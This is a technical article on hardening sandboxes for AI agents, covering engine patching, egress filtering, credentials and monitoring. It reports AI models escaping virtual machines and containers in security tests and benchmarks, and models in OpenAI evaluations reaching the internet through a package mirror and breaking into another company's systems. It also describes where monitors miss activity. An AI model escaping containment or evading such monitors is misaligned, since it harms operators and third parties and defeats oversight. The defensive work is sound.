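Projects such as runc and Firecracker usually publish a flaw and its fix on the same day, but the fix can take months to reach the hosts that run agents. In May 2026, two of the five sandbox products that Andronchik and Lokhmakov studied still installed engines with published flaws by default. One of the missing fixes had been available for 90 days.

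### A second inventory

An image scan would have missed these flaws, because the engine and the host kernel aren't in the image. A team that runs its own hosts needs a separate list of this software, showing the version on each machine and who supplies its updates.

| Software | Who supplies the fix | When the fix takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Host kernel, including KVM | The host's Linux distribution | After a restart or a live patch |
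| runc | Docker or the Linux distribution | When the next container starts |
| gVisor, Firecracker or another microVM engine | The engine's project or the sandbox product | When each sandbox restarts |
| Guest kernel in a microVM | The sandbox product | When a sandbox starts from an updated template |
| Libraries the engine uses, such as those for networking | The Linux distribution or the sandbox product | When each sandbox restarts |

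The guest kernel also needs patching, which is easy to forget. Taking control of an outdated guest kernel is often the first step towards attacking the engine. E2B fixes the kernel version when a customer builds a template, so templates built before 27 November 2025 keep kernel 6.1.102 until the customer rebuilds them, while newer ones have 6.1.158.

Advisories for the isolation layer are also harder to find than those for an image. When Andronchik and Lokhmakov searched OSV by package name, they found nothing for Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor, libkrun or gVisor. OSV does have a record of a recent Firecracker flaw, OSV's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), but the record comes from the general CVE entry, so a search by package name can miss it. For runc, a keyword search of the NVD missed an advisory that OSV listed without a CVE. It is safest to follow each project's own security advisories and release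 notes as well as a database.

### Two years of published flaws

Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted the CVEs published between 20 May 2024 and 20 May 2026 and checked what testing each project does in public. The last column refers to fuzzing, a kind of automated testing explained below.

| Software | CVEs | Possible escapes | Public fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| runc | 4 | 4 | Two narrow tests |
| gVisor | 3 | 0 | Continuous |
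| Firecracker | 2 | 2 | None |
| Cloud Hypervisor | 2 | 1 | 18 tests, compiled but not run |
| libkrun | 0 | 0 | None |
| Linux kernel | About 3,500 | Not counted | Continuous |

The kernel had about 300 times as many CVEs as the five engines combined. Many are in drivers and features that a given host never uses, but any that an ordinary program can trigger endanger containers. For example, two flaws in the kernel's code for communication between virtual machines and their hosts directly affected runc containers. As with Copy Fail, microVMs and gVisor largely protected the host from them.

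Three runc flaws became public together on 5 November 2025. All three were mistakes in how runc handles a container's mounts and special system files, and each could let a malicious container escape to the host. Three earlier runc flaws, from 2019 and 2023, were of the same kind. Of the 16 CVEs in runc's history, 13 allow container escapes, so a team that uses ordinary containers should expect more escape flaws.

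The three gVisor flaws were less severe. Two came from weak random numbers and could reveal identifying details such as a local network address. The third affected only security inside the sandbox. gVisor's one published escape dates from 2018.

Both Firecracker flaws could affect the host, though nobody had published a complete takeover using either. One was in a virtual device and the other in the jailer, a helper program that confines Firecracker itself. Cloud Hypervisor had a memory error in its virtual disk that could lead to a full escape, and a design mistake that could expose the host's files.

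Severity scores are no more consistent for engines than for packages in an image. The Cloud Hypervisor design mistake scored 7.2 on GitHub and 9.1 in the official CVE record. The same organisation assigned both scores, and its two assessments differed only on whether an attacker needs local access.

### Why zero flaws may mean that nobody looked

libkrun's record of no CVEs could mean that it has no serious flaws, that nobody has looked hard for them, or that its developers fixed some without requesting a CVE. Andronchik and Lokhmakov consider the second explanation the most likely. libkrun has about 72,000 lines of code, not many fewer than Firecracker's 85,000, but Firecracker has 16 times as many stars on GitHub, a rough measure of attention. Firecracker has had five CVEs in its history. The study therefore leaves libkrun out of its ranking by CVE count, and treats its risk as unmeasured.

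Unlike a CVE count, a fuzzer's results can indicate whether easily found flaws remain. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of unusual or malformed inputs and records any that cause a crash or another error. Continuous fuzzing tests each new version of the code and reuses earlier inputs that reached new parts of it, so its coverage tends to grow. If a fuzzer has run for years and now finds little, the flaws that are easiest to find are probably gone.

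Google's syzkaller looks for kernel flaws by generating sequences of system calls. It tests both Linux and gVisor continuously and publishes the results. According to a survey that Andronchik and Lokhmakov cite, it has reported more than 5,000 kernel bugs. Virtual devices can also have many undiscovered flaws. Baviskar and colleagues describe V-Shuttle, a fuzzer that found 35 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the virtual machine programs QEMU and VirtualBox.

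A fuzzer finds flaws only if someone runs it. Cloud Hypervisor's code includes 18 fuzz tests, including one for the virtual disk that had the memory error. The project's automated checks compile these tests for every proposed change but don't run them. A developer from the Qubes OS security team found the flaw by reading the code. Running the disk test every night might have found it earlier.

Fuzzing is best at finding crashes and memory errors, but it can easily miss a design mistake, where the program does exactly what its developers intended. An internal review, rather than fuzzing, found Cloud Hypervisor's other flaw.

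The study found no public evidence that a fuzzer had discovered any of the five recent CVEs in gVisor and Cloud Hypervisor. gVisor's fuzzing may still be useful, because developers may fix a bug it finds without requesting a CVE. Companies may also fuzz their engines privately. Amazon probably does so for Firecracker, but outsiders can't check how thoroughly.

### From a released fix to a patched host

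For every runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor flaw in the two-year period, the project released a fix on the day it published the advisory. The developers had known about the flaws beforehand and withheld the details until the fix was ready, so the matching dates measure how well they coordinated publication, not how long the repair took.

After that, the sandbox product has to adopt the new engine, the operator has to install it, and existing sandboxes may have to restart. The study measured the first of these steps.

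| Product | Engine in May 2026 | Published fixes it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor 44.0 | Two, available for 90 and 7 days |
| E2B, self-hosted | A build based on Firecracker 1.14.1 | One, available for at least 44 days, and possibly another |
| E2B, hosted | Not public | Unknown |
| microsandbox | libkrun, updated every one to three months | None published |
| gVisor | The current release | None |
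| Daytona, installed as documented | runc 1.3.5, supplied with Docker | None |

Products with stronger isolation weren't always kept up to date. Daytona's ordinary containers had the weakest isolation in the study but ran on a current engine, while two of the three microVM products ran on outdated ones.

### The Firecracker fix of April 2026

On 7 April 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) disclosed a flaw in Firecracker's PCI transport, one of two ways for a virtual machine to communicate with its virtual devices. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), someone with root access in the virtual machine could crash Firecracker or possibly run code on the host. Running code on the host would also require other conditions, such as a custom guest kernel. Versions 1.14.4 and 1.15.1 fixed the flaw.

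At least 44 days later, self-hosted E2B still used a build based on version 1.14.1 by default. E2B had released two newer builds in May, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov concluded that neither contained the fix. The notes for one described a repair to saving and restoring sandboxes.

Even without the fix, those sandboxes may not have been open to attack. The PCI transport is off unless the operator turns it on, and the study doesn't establish whether E2B did. An operator who used the PCI transport could switch back to the older one without waiting for a new version, though AWS warns that this may slow disk and network access.

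E2B's release process partly explains why self-hosted users can wait longer. Its guide to Firecracker builds, *fc-versions*, tells developers to try a new version on some users, then extend it to everyone, and change the self-hosted default only once the version has proved stable. This is a sensible way to avoid breaking sandboxes, but urgent security fixes need a faster process. Because the self-hosted default changes last, it doesn't reliably show which version E2B's hosted customers were running.

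### Frozen versions and silent fixes

arrakis adopted Cloud Hypervisor 44.0 on 4 February 2025 and hadn't changed it 471 days later. Cloud Hypervisor had put out 12 releases in that time. For most of the period, arrakis lacked no fix for a published flaw, so the 471 days overstate its known exposure. But the version was a fixed number in an installation script, with no automatic process to propose a newer one. When the first important fix came out, on 20 February 2026, nothing prompted an update.

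gVisor has the opposite pattern. For its four most recent CVEs, the repaired version came out between 165 and 458 days before the CVE. Anyone who installed each new release had the fix long before a scanner could have reported the flaw. However, a team that had frozen its version would have had no warning for up to 15 months, even though attackers could read the change in gVisor's public code.

Other projects also release security-related fixes without a CVE. On the day of the PCI fix, Firecracker also fixed a bug that let a virtual machine make the host use too much memory, and the release notes list no CVE for it. A team that updates only when a scanner reports a CVE would miss fixes like this one.

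Some packages never receive a fix. Ubuntu didn't patch the three November flaws in 24.04's standard runc package because its maintainers judged that adapting the fixes to the older version would be too disruptive. Ubuntu did patch a separate edition of runc in its Snap package format. Daytona's documented installation avoided the problem by getting runc from Docker, but an operator who installed Ubuntu's standard package instead could have applied every available update and still had all three flaws.

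Neither arrakis nor self-hosted E2B appears to have announced the missing engine fixes since the study. E2B's *Changelog* (2026) lists patches for dependencies and base images on 14 July but does not mention Firecracker. Users who follow the arrakis setup instructions, reproduced by the software directory Ecosyste.ms, download prebuilt programs and may not notice which engine version they get. Operators of both products, and anyone still running the old open-source Daytona, should check the engine's version on the host.

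### How well does the boundary hold against a capable model?

In an August 2026 test by the security company Trail of Bits, OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber broke out of a virtual machine (Dinaburg, 2026, *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*). It first used published flaws, then flaws whose fixes were unlabelled or hadn't reached the distribution, and finally mainly previously unknown flaws.

The target was a general-purpose QEMU virtual machine on a developer's computer, so the result doesn't carry over directly to Firecracker or gVisor. The host ran Debian 12, which was one release behind, and its owner had turned off some processor protections. The model's agent program also ran outside the virtual machine, so it could continue after a crash that would have ended an ordinary sandbox session. The first round ended with the host freezing, which Dinaburg counts as an escape because he expected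 that a little more work would have produced one. Still, the third round is strong evidence that installing every available update isn't enough.

No published test appears to show that well-configured, fully patched containers withstand escape attempts by current models. The closest is SandboxEscapeBench, described in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026). In each of its 18 tasks, a model tries to read a file outside a container that has a known weakness. These weaknesses range from unsafe settings to old kernel flaws. Each container runs inside a virtual machine, so a model that escapes the container still can't reach the real host.

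In the first tests, GPT-5 succeeded in half of its attempts. It and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored 40% at the middle level of difficulty, but no model solved any task at the two hardest levels, even though each of those containers had a known flaw. About two months later, Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once in five attempts. It had 40 times as many tokens to work with, which may account for some of the improvement.

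These results show how dangerous an unpatched flaw can be, but not how often a careful configuration fails, because every container had a weakness. Many of the early attempts cost only about a dollar. Telling Opus 4.5 which weakness was present roughly doubled its success on hard tasks, but helped GPT-5 little. A published CVE could give an attacker the same kind of help.

Failed attacks can give defenders a warning. In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures, the sandbox had stopped responding, usually because the attack had broken it. If a platform quietly restarted a crashed sandbox and let the agent try again, defenders would miss that warning. The platform should stop the task, keep the logs and have somebody investigate, especially if the whole host crashed.

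### Faster updates

Installing updates promptly protects against published flaws and flaws whose fixes nobody has labelled as security fixes, as long as the team follows releases as well as CVEs. This would probably have stopped the first of Dinaburg's three rounds and made the second much harder. However, an older host distribution can be fully updated and still lack a fix.

A reasonable policy would be to install fixes for possible escapes within a day or two and other engine releases within a week or so, after trying them on a few hosts. These deadlines are a judgement, not an established standard. A team that pins its engine version needs an automatic reminder to update it, just as it does for a base image.

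An older release series is a good choice, but only while its developers still provide fixes. New features can bring new flaws. The Firecracker flaw, for example, first appeared in version 1.13.0, and the project fixed it in the 1.14 series as well as in 1.15.

### Live patching

A live patch changes the host's kernel while it is running, so the team doesn't have to move every sandbox and restart the machine. This is useful for a serious kernel flaw, including one in KVM. A live patch doesn't update Firecracker or gVisor's Sentry, which are ordinary processes on the host. To update those, the team can start new sandboxes with the repaired version and set a deadline for closing the old ones.

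Live patching also can't deliver a fix that the distribution hasn't prepared. Some kernel changes are too extensive to apply this way, so hosts still need regular restarts.

### Fewer devices

Each virtual device adds code that a hostile program can attack. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes Dinaburg's warning that even a display adds to the risk. A coding agent rarely needs a display, sound or USB, so a team can usually remove them without affecting the agent's work. Sandboxes that left the PCI transport off, for example, were never exposed to the Firecracker flaw.

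According to SC Media's *AI agent repeatedly escapes virtual machine in security test*, Trail of Bits recommends specialised systems such as Firecracker, along with restricted access and rapid patching. The advice is sensible, but the test didn't include Firecracker. Before the third round, Dinaburg rebuilt QEMU with only the features he needed, and the model still escaped. Removing devices leaves an attacker fewer targets, but the remaining devices can still have flaws, as can setup code such as Firecracker's jailer.

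### AI-assisted bug finding

Defenders can use the same models to look for flaws before attackers do. KernelGPT, described by Andronchik and Lokhmakov, used GPT-4 to write descriptions of kernel functions that the fuzzer syzkaller couldn't yet test. Syzkaller then found 24 previously unknown bugs. Anthropic reported the Firecracker PCI flaw to Amazon, though AWS didn't say in its notice whether a model found it.

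A host remains vulnerable to a known flaw until it runs the repaired version. Developers had fixed 12 of the 24 bugs KernelGPT found by the time the paper came out. For sandbox products with frozen engines, more discoveries could increase the danger for a while, because attackers can study each published fix to locate the flaw. AI-assisted searching is therefore most useful to teams that can already update quickly.

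### A second boundary

Marchand and colleagues report that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises against relying only on the kernel to separate containers. The Centre recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it that removes unnecessary privileges and network access. An attacker who escapes the container reaches only the virtual machine's kernel and needs another flaw to reach the host.

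The Firecracker flaw shows why the inner layer matters. Exploiting it required root access in the virtual machine. An agent running as an ordinary user in a restricted container would first have needed a way to become root in the virtual machine. In the default sandboxes of arrakis and microsandbox, the agent's programs already ran as root. Restricting the host's services also helps. In Dinaburg's test, AppArmor stopped the model from exploiting a flaw in the host's printing service, although the model later found a different route.

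The two boundaries should depend on different code. A container inside another container adds little protection against a kernel flaw. A container inside a microVM is better, but only if the team keeps both the guest kernel and the engine up to date.

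## What must be secured around the sandbox?

A sandbox has to exchange data with other systems to be useful, and hostile code can attack or misuse any of them. In July 2026, models under test at OpenAI reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in an internal package mirror. Scanning the sandbox's image couldn't have found these flaws, because the mirror was a separate service. A stronger isolation engine wouldn't have removed them either, since the sandboxes had permission to use the mirror.

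### What the sandbox connects to

In the Python job from the earlier examples, the sandbox needs a package mirror to install a dependency, and perhaps a proxy to reach a few other addresses. The agent program also needs a model endpoint, the address where it sends prompts and receives the model's answers. When the job ends, programs on the host read the changed files, the test results and the logs. A flaw in any of these services or programs can let an attacker bypass the isolation engine, even if the engine itself works correctly.

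Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, points out that unrestricted outbound traffic is enough to steal whatever the code can read, so an attacker often doesn't need to exploit a flaw. The article promotes Vercel's own sandbox and firewall, but the argument applies to any engine.

Podala Narasimha uses a rule of thumb, which Willison popularised, that serious harm usually requires an agent session to combine three things: untrusted content, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and a way to communicate externally or change something. Removing any one greatly limits what a prompt injection can do. A coding agent can rarely avoid untrusted content, so the defender mostly has to restrict the other two.

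If the agent program runs outside the sandbox, the sandbox only carries out commands and needs no connection to the model endpoint. Podala Narasimha's design for Kubernetes works this way, and its sandboxes normally have no external network access. The agent program still reads whatever the sandbox returns, so it needs its own restrictions.

### OpenAI's remedies

OpenAI's technical report on the July incident, published in late August, describes some defences as already required and others as still in development.

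| Measure | What it does | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machines | Keep high-risk or untrusted code away from the host | In place |
| Two layers of network isolation | Apply one set of limits at the sandbox and a separate set across the cluster | In place |
| Hardened supporting services | Isolate, restrict or replace the services that sandboxes can reach | Under way |
| Automated security testing | Uses OpenAI's models to look for flaws and check that the barriers hold | In development, with first assessments by existing security teams |
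| Rapid shutdown | Lets staff stop evaluations by workload, agent or task | In development |

The second network layer addresses the main weakness of OpenAI's old design, in which sandboxes had no direct internet access but could reach a service that did. Separate network limits on the cluster should still block traffic from that service if it is compromised. This works only if neither the sandbox nor the service can change those limits, and OpenAI's new design includes controls to prevent such changes. The two layers should also run on different software, or one flaw could defeat both.

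OpenAI had already tightened the mirror's security on 5 and 6 July, after earlier misuse, by blocking the functions it knew were vulnerable and removing a credential that many sandboxes shared. A different, unknown flaw still made the July incident possible. Fixing a service's known flaws is necessary, but the network behind the service has to stay safe even if someone takes over the service.

Several of the August plans have since moved forward. In October, OpenAI stopped letting its most advanced models access the internet during training, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published the same day, describes tests in which the company's strongest models attacked its own barriers. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet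 and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. These results are a good reason not to assume that a barrier is secure because it is in place.

Under measures that OpenAI announced in November, work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving an order (日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026)). That is fast enough to interrupt a long attack, but not to prevent the theft of a password, which code can send in a fraction of a second.

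No outside test of OpenAI's new virtual machines and network layers appears to be public, so the case for them rests mainly on the company's own account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning during six days at OpenAI, but the company's planned remedies were outside their scope. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names four organisations that will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.

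Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI is also changing how it trains and instructs its models. In an early experiment, using the instructions and agent software from its public products reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. But the July evaluations launched tens of thousands of agents, and at that scale even a rare behaviour will probably occur.

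### Denying outbound traffic by default

A restricted environment starts with no outbound access, and the team then permits the destinations the job needs. This limits where stolen data can go and which other machines hostile code can attack. It also prevents ordinary work, such as searching the web for an error message, reading a library's documentation or copying code from a repository the team hasn't permitted.

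Podala Narasimha's October 2026 framework applies this rule to Kubernetes. The framework includes no measured results, so it is best treated as a checklist. Its sample policy lets an agent program connect to three destinations: the cluster's name service, a gateway that checks the agent's actions, and one model endpoint.

Standard Kubernetes network rules use IP addresses, which outside services often change. Rules based on domain names need extra software, and support differs between cloud providers. Google and Microsoft offer such rules in their Kubernetes services, though Microsoft's is a paid option that may slow down when one pod (the unit in which Kubernetes runs containers) sends more than about 1,000 requests a second. On Amazon's service, the team has to install a networking tool such as Cilium or force all traffic through a proxy.

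DNS, the service that translates domain names into IP addresses, also needs a filter. A lookup can carry a small amount of data out in the requested name, even if every other connection is blocked. Podala Narasimha's sample policy leaves this route open by letting the agent program look up any name. A team that copies the policy should limit lookups to the permitted destinations. Vercel's strictest setting blocks DNS along with everything else, but the default allows unrestricted internet access.

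Vercel's firewall, for example, filters connections by domain name. It runs on the host, where code in the microVM can't change it. When a program opens an encrypted connection, it normally sends the server's name before encryption begins. The firewall compares that name with a list of permitted domains, checks the IP address against a second list, and then passes the encrypted data through without reading it.

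A filter that doesn't read the data can't distinguish a harmless download from an upload of the whole repository to the same site. Allowing all traffic to a public code-hosting site therefore gives hostile code somewhere to put stolen files. It helps to allow less, such as one storage folder instead of a whole storage service. Vercel can also decrypt traffic to chosen domains and apply rules to individual requests, but programs that accept only the server's original certificate will then refuse to connect.

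The software that enforces an allowlist can also fail. In October 2026, the security company AIR disclosed a filtering flaw in Vercel Sandbox that could let an agent leak data through an approved server (Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*). Vercel had no patch as of 13 October and does not appear to have announced one since.

Vercel has offered hackers a share of $1 million for breaking either the microVM or the network controls. Each flaw earns up to $50,000, according to The Stack's *Vercel puts $1m on the table for hackers to escape its sandbox*. Including the network controls is sensible because an attacker who defeats them can steal the sandbox's data without breaking the microVM.

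### A read-only package mirror

A mirror can block known malicious packages and delay new releases. But it usually has its own internet connection, and untrusted code constantly sends it requests. That makes it part of the sandbox's boundary, so it needs to be patched as promptly as the isolation engine and listed in the same inventory.

A sandbox should be able to use the mirror only to download approved packages. It shouldn't be able to upload files, change the mirror's settings or make the mirror fetch an address the sandbox chooses. If one sandbox can write to the mirror, it can plant a package or an image for another sandbox to download. Pinning by digest would expose the substitution, but only for downloads the team has pinned.

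A safer arrangement, though not one that OpenAI describes, splits the mirror between two machines. The first downloads packages from the internet, checks them, and copies the approved files to the second, which serves the sandboxes and has no route to the internet. An attacker who takes over the second machine can still interfere with other sandboxes but can't use it to reach the internet.

A shared mirror can also connect sandboxes that should be separate. Wijk and colleagues note that the software OpenAI used wasn't explicitly designed to isolate its users' activity. Each sandbox should therefore have its own credential and be unable to detect what others have requested. For tests of especially capable models, a separate copy of the mirror for each run is safer still, though it requires more storage and takes longer to prepare.

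These limits will break some installations. A package may be missing from the mirror, or too new to have passed the delay. Some packages download extra programs from their makers' websites during installation, and that step will fail even if the package itself is on the mirror. Someone has to handle requests for additions, because frustrated developers may otherwise turn the restrictions off.

OpenAI eventually removed the mirror from the affected research environment. A team can do the same if it installs every dependency in the image. This works much better for a benchmark with a fixed list of packages than for a general coding agent.

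### Credentials the agent never sees

A stolen credential can still work after the sandbox is gone. The simplest defence is to issue a new credential for each task, valid for about an hour and for only one service. A long task can fail when its credential expires, so the platform also needs a safe way to renew it.

A stronger defence keeps the credential out of the sandbox, so copying every file there doesn't reveal it. In Tuttle's description of Vercel Sandbox, the agent's program sends a request without a key. The firewall on the host decrypts the request, adds the key and forwards the request over a new encrypted connection. It does this only for the destination the team has configured.

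While the sandbox is running, hostile code can still make requests that use the key, so it could delete a database if the key permits that. The team should choose a key with few permissions and have the firewall add it only to certain kinds of request, such as submitting a result. The firewall should also replace any key that the sandbox supplies. Otherwise, code could use an attacker's key to upload data to the attacker's account at an approved service, such as the model provider.

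The software that adds keys can have flaws too. Docker Sandboxes recorded which domains a developer had approved for a third-party kit but didn't check them again on later runs, so a malicious update to the kit could have redirected the developer's key to an attacker. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reports that the flaw, CVE-2026-136998, affected keys for 13 services and that the security logs didn't record the key's use. Docker fixed it in version 0.55.0 on 30 November. Users of versions from 0.43.0 onwards should upgrade, review their earlier approvals and replace their keys if they see suspicious activity.

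On Kubernetes, a container may also automatically receive a token for the cluster's control server. Depending on its permissions, that token could let code read other programs' secrets or start a new container. Podala Narasimha turns the token off for sandboxes. Teams should also block the internal address where programs on many rented servers can get cloud credentials. Without the token or cloud credentials, a sandbox can't deploy the application it has just built, so a separate service has to do it.

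Some agents need such access because their job is to manage a cluster. In Podala Narasimha's design, these agents hold no cluster credentials either. They send each request to a gateway, which checks both the action and its details. For example, the gateway may let an agent change the number of running copies of a service but refuse to set it to zero. The cluster's control server also enforces some of the same rules, so those rules still apply if an attacker steals a token and bypasses the gateway. When an agent acts for a person, a combined token limits it to actions that both the agent and that person may take.

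### The Python job with these limits

The job doesn't need all its access at once. The table gives one possible plan, which follows Tuttle's advice to narrow access as the work proceeds.

| Phase | Network access | Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | The package mirror and the project's repository | A token for the private package, which the proxy adds |
| Editing | The package mirror | None |
| Tests | The test database | A password for a temporary database with invented data |
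| Delivery | None, because the host collects the changed files | None |
| Afterwards | None, because the platform deletes the sandbox | None, because the platform revokes the password and token |

An agent will usually switch between editing and testing many times, which is practical because Vercel can change a sandbox's network rules without restarting it. But any process left over from the tests would regain access to the mirror when the agent returned to editing, so the platform should end those processes before restoring access. The tests can use a real password because the database holds nothing worth stealing and disappears after the job.

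Deleting the sandbox discards downloaded packages and partly finished work, so the next task starts more slowly and a developer can't return to the same session. Before deleting it, the platform should copy the logs to a place the sandbox can't write to, because an investigator may need them weeks later.

### Programs that read the agent's output

The files an agent changes are still untrusted after the sandbox is gone. A repository can contain build scripts, test settings and editor configuration that run automatically when someone opens or builds the project. If the developer pulls the agent's changes onto a laptop and runs the tests there, the code runs with the developer's own access. On a build server that holds publishing credentials, the code can run with the server's access.

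The host should collect a list of changed lines instead of the whole directory, and highlight any change to a file that can run automatically. The first build and test after delivery should run in a separate sandbox that has no credentials. For evaluations, the scoring program should run where the agent can't change it.

Podala Narasimha recommends that the agent propose changes to live systems for a person to review, with a record that allows them to be undone. This slows urgent repairs, and tired reviewers may approve too much. He acknowledges that a hijacked agent can still propose a subtly harmful change, which only a careful reviewer will catch.

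### Detecting and stopping an attack

Some attacks will get past these limits, so the platform also has to monitor activity while the agent works. Podala Narasimha suggests Tetragon and Falco, which observe programs from within the host's kernel. Tetragon can stop a process that tries to open a cluster token in a sandbox that shouldn't have one. Falco can report unexpected shells, network connections and file changes.

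Detection rules written for server programs need adjusting for agents, because a shell opening in a web shop's container is suspicious, while a coding agent opens shells constantly. Blocked connections, attempts to gain root access and requests to neighbouring machines are better warning signs. OpenAI is adding tripwires, which could include fake credentials that no legitimate program would use.

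The choice of engine affects what these tools can observe, because a monitor in the host's kernel may miss much of what happens inside a microVM or gVisor. Podala Narasimha combines gVisor or a virtual machine with Tetragon's file rule, but it is unclear how often that rule would work. A team can put another monitor inside the guest, though code that gains root there may be able to turn it off. Network and mirror logs are more trustworthy because another machine records them.

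Alerts help only if staff act on them. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that the run didn't need to stop. Such decisions are hard when the models are supposed to be attacking something. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It also uses other models to check its agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into another company's systems, though detecting a past incident in a test is easier than detecting a new kind of attack.

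Podala Narasimha recommends a single command that revokes an agent's identity, closes its gateway sessions, cuts off its network access and shuts it down. Staff should rehearse it, since a forgotten credential or an open connection could otherwise keep working. Automatic stops will sometimes interrupt harmless jobs. A coding agent normally has to repeat only a few minutes of work, but stopping an agent halfway through repairing a live database can cause damage, so the team needs to decide in advance how to leave each system in a safe state.
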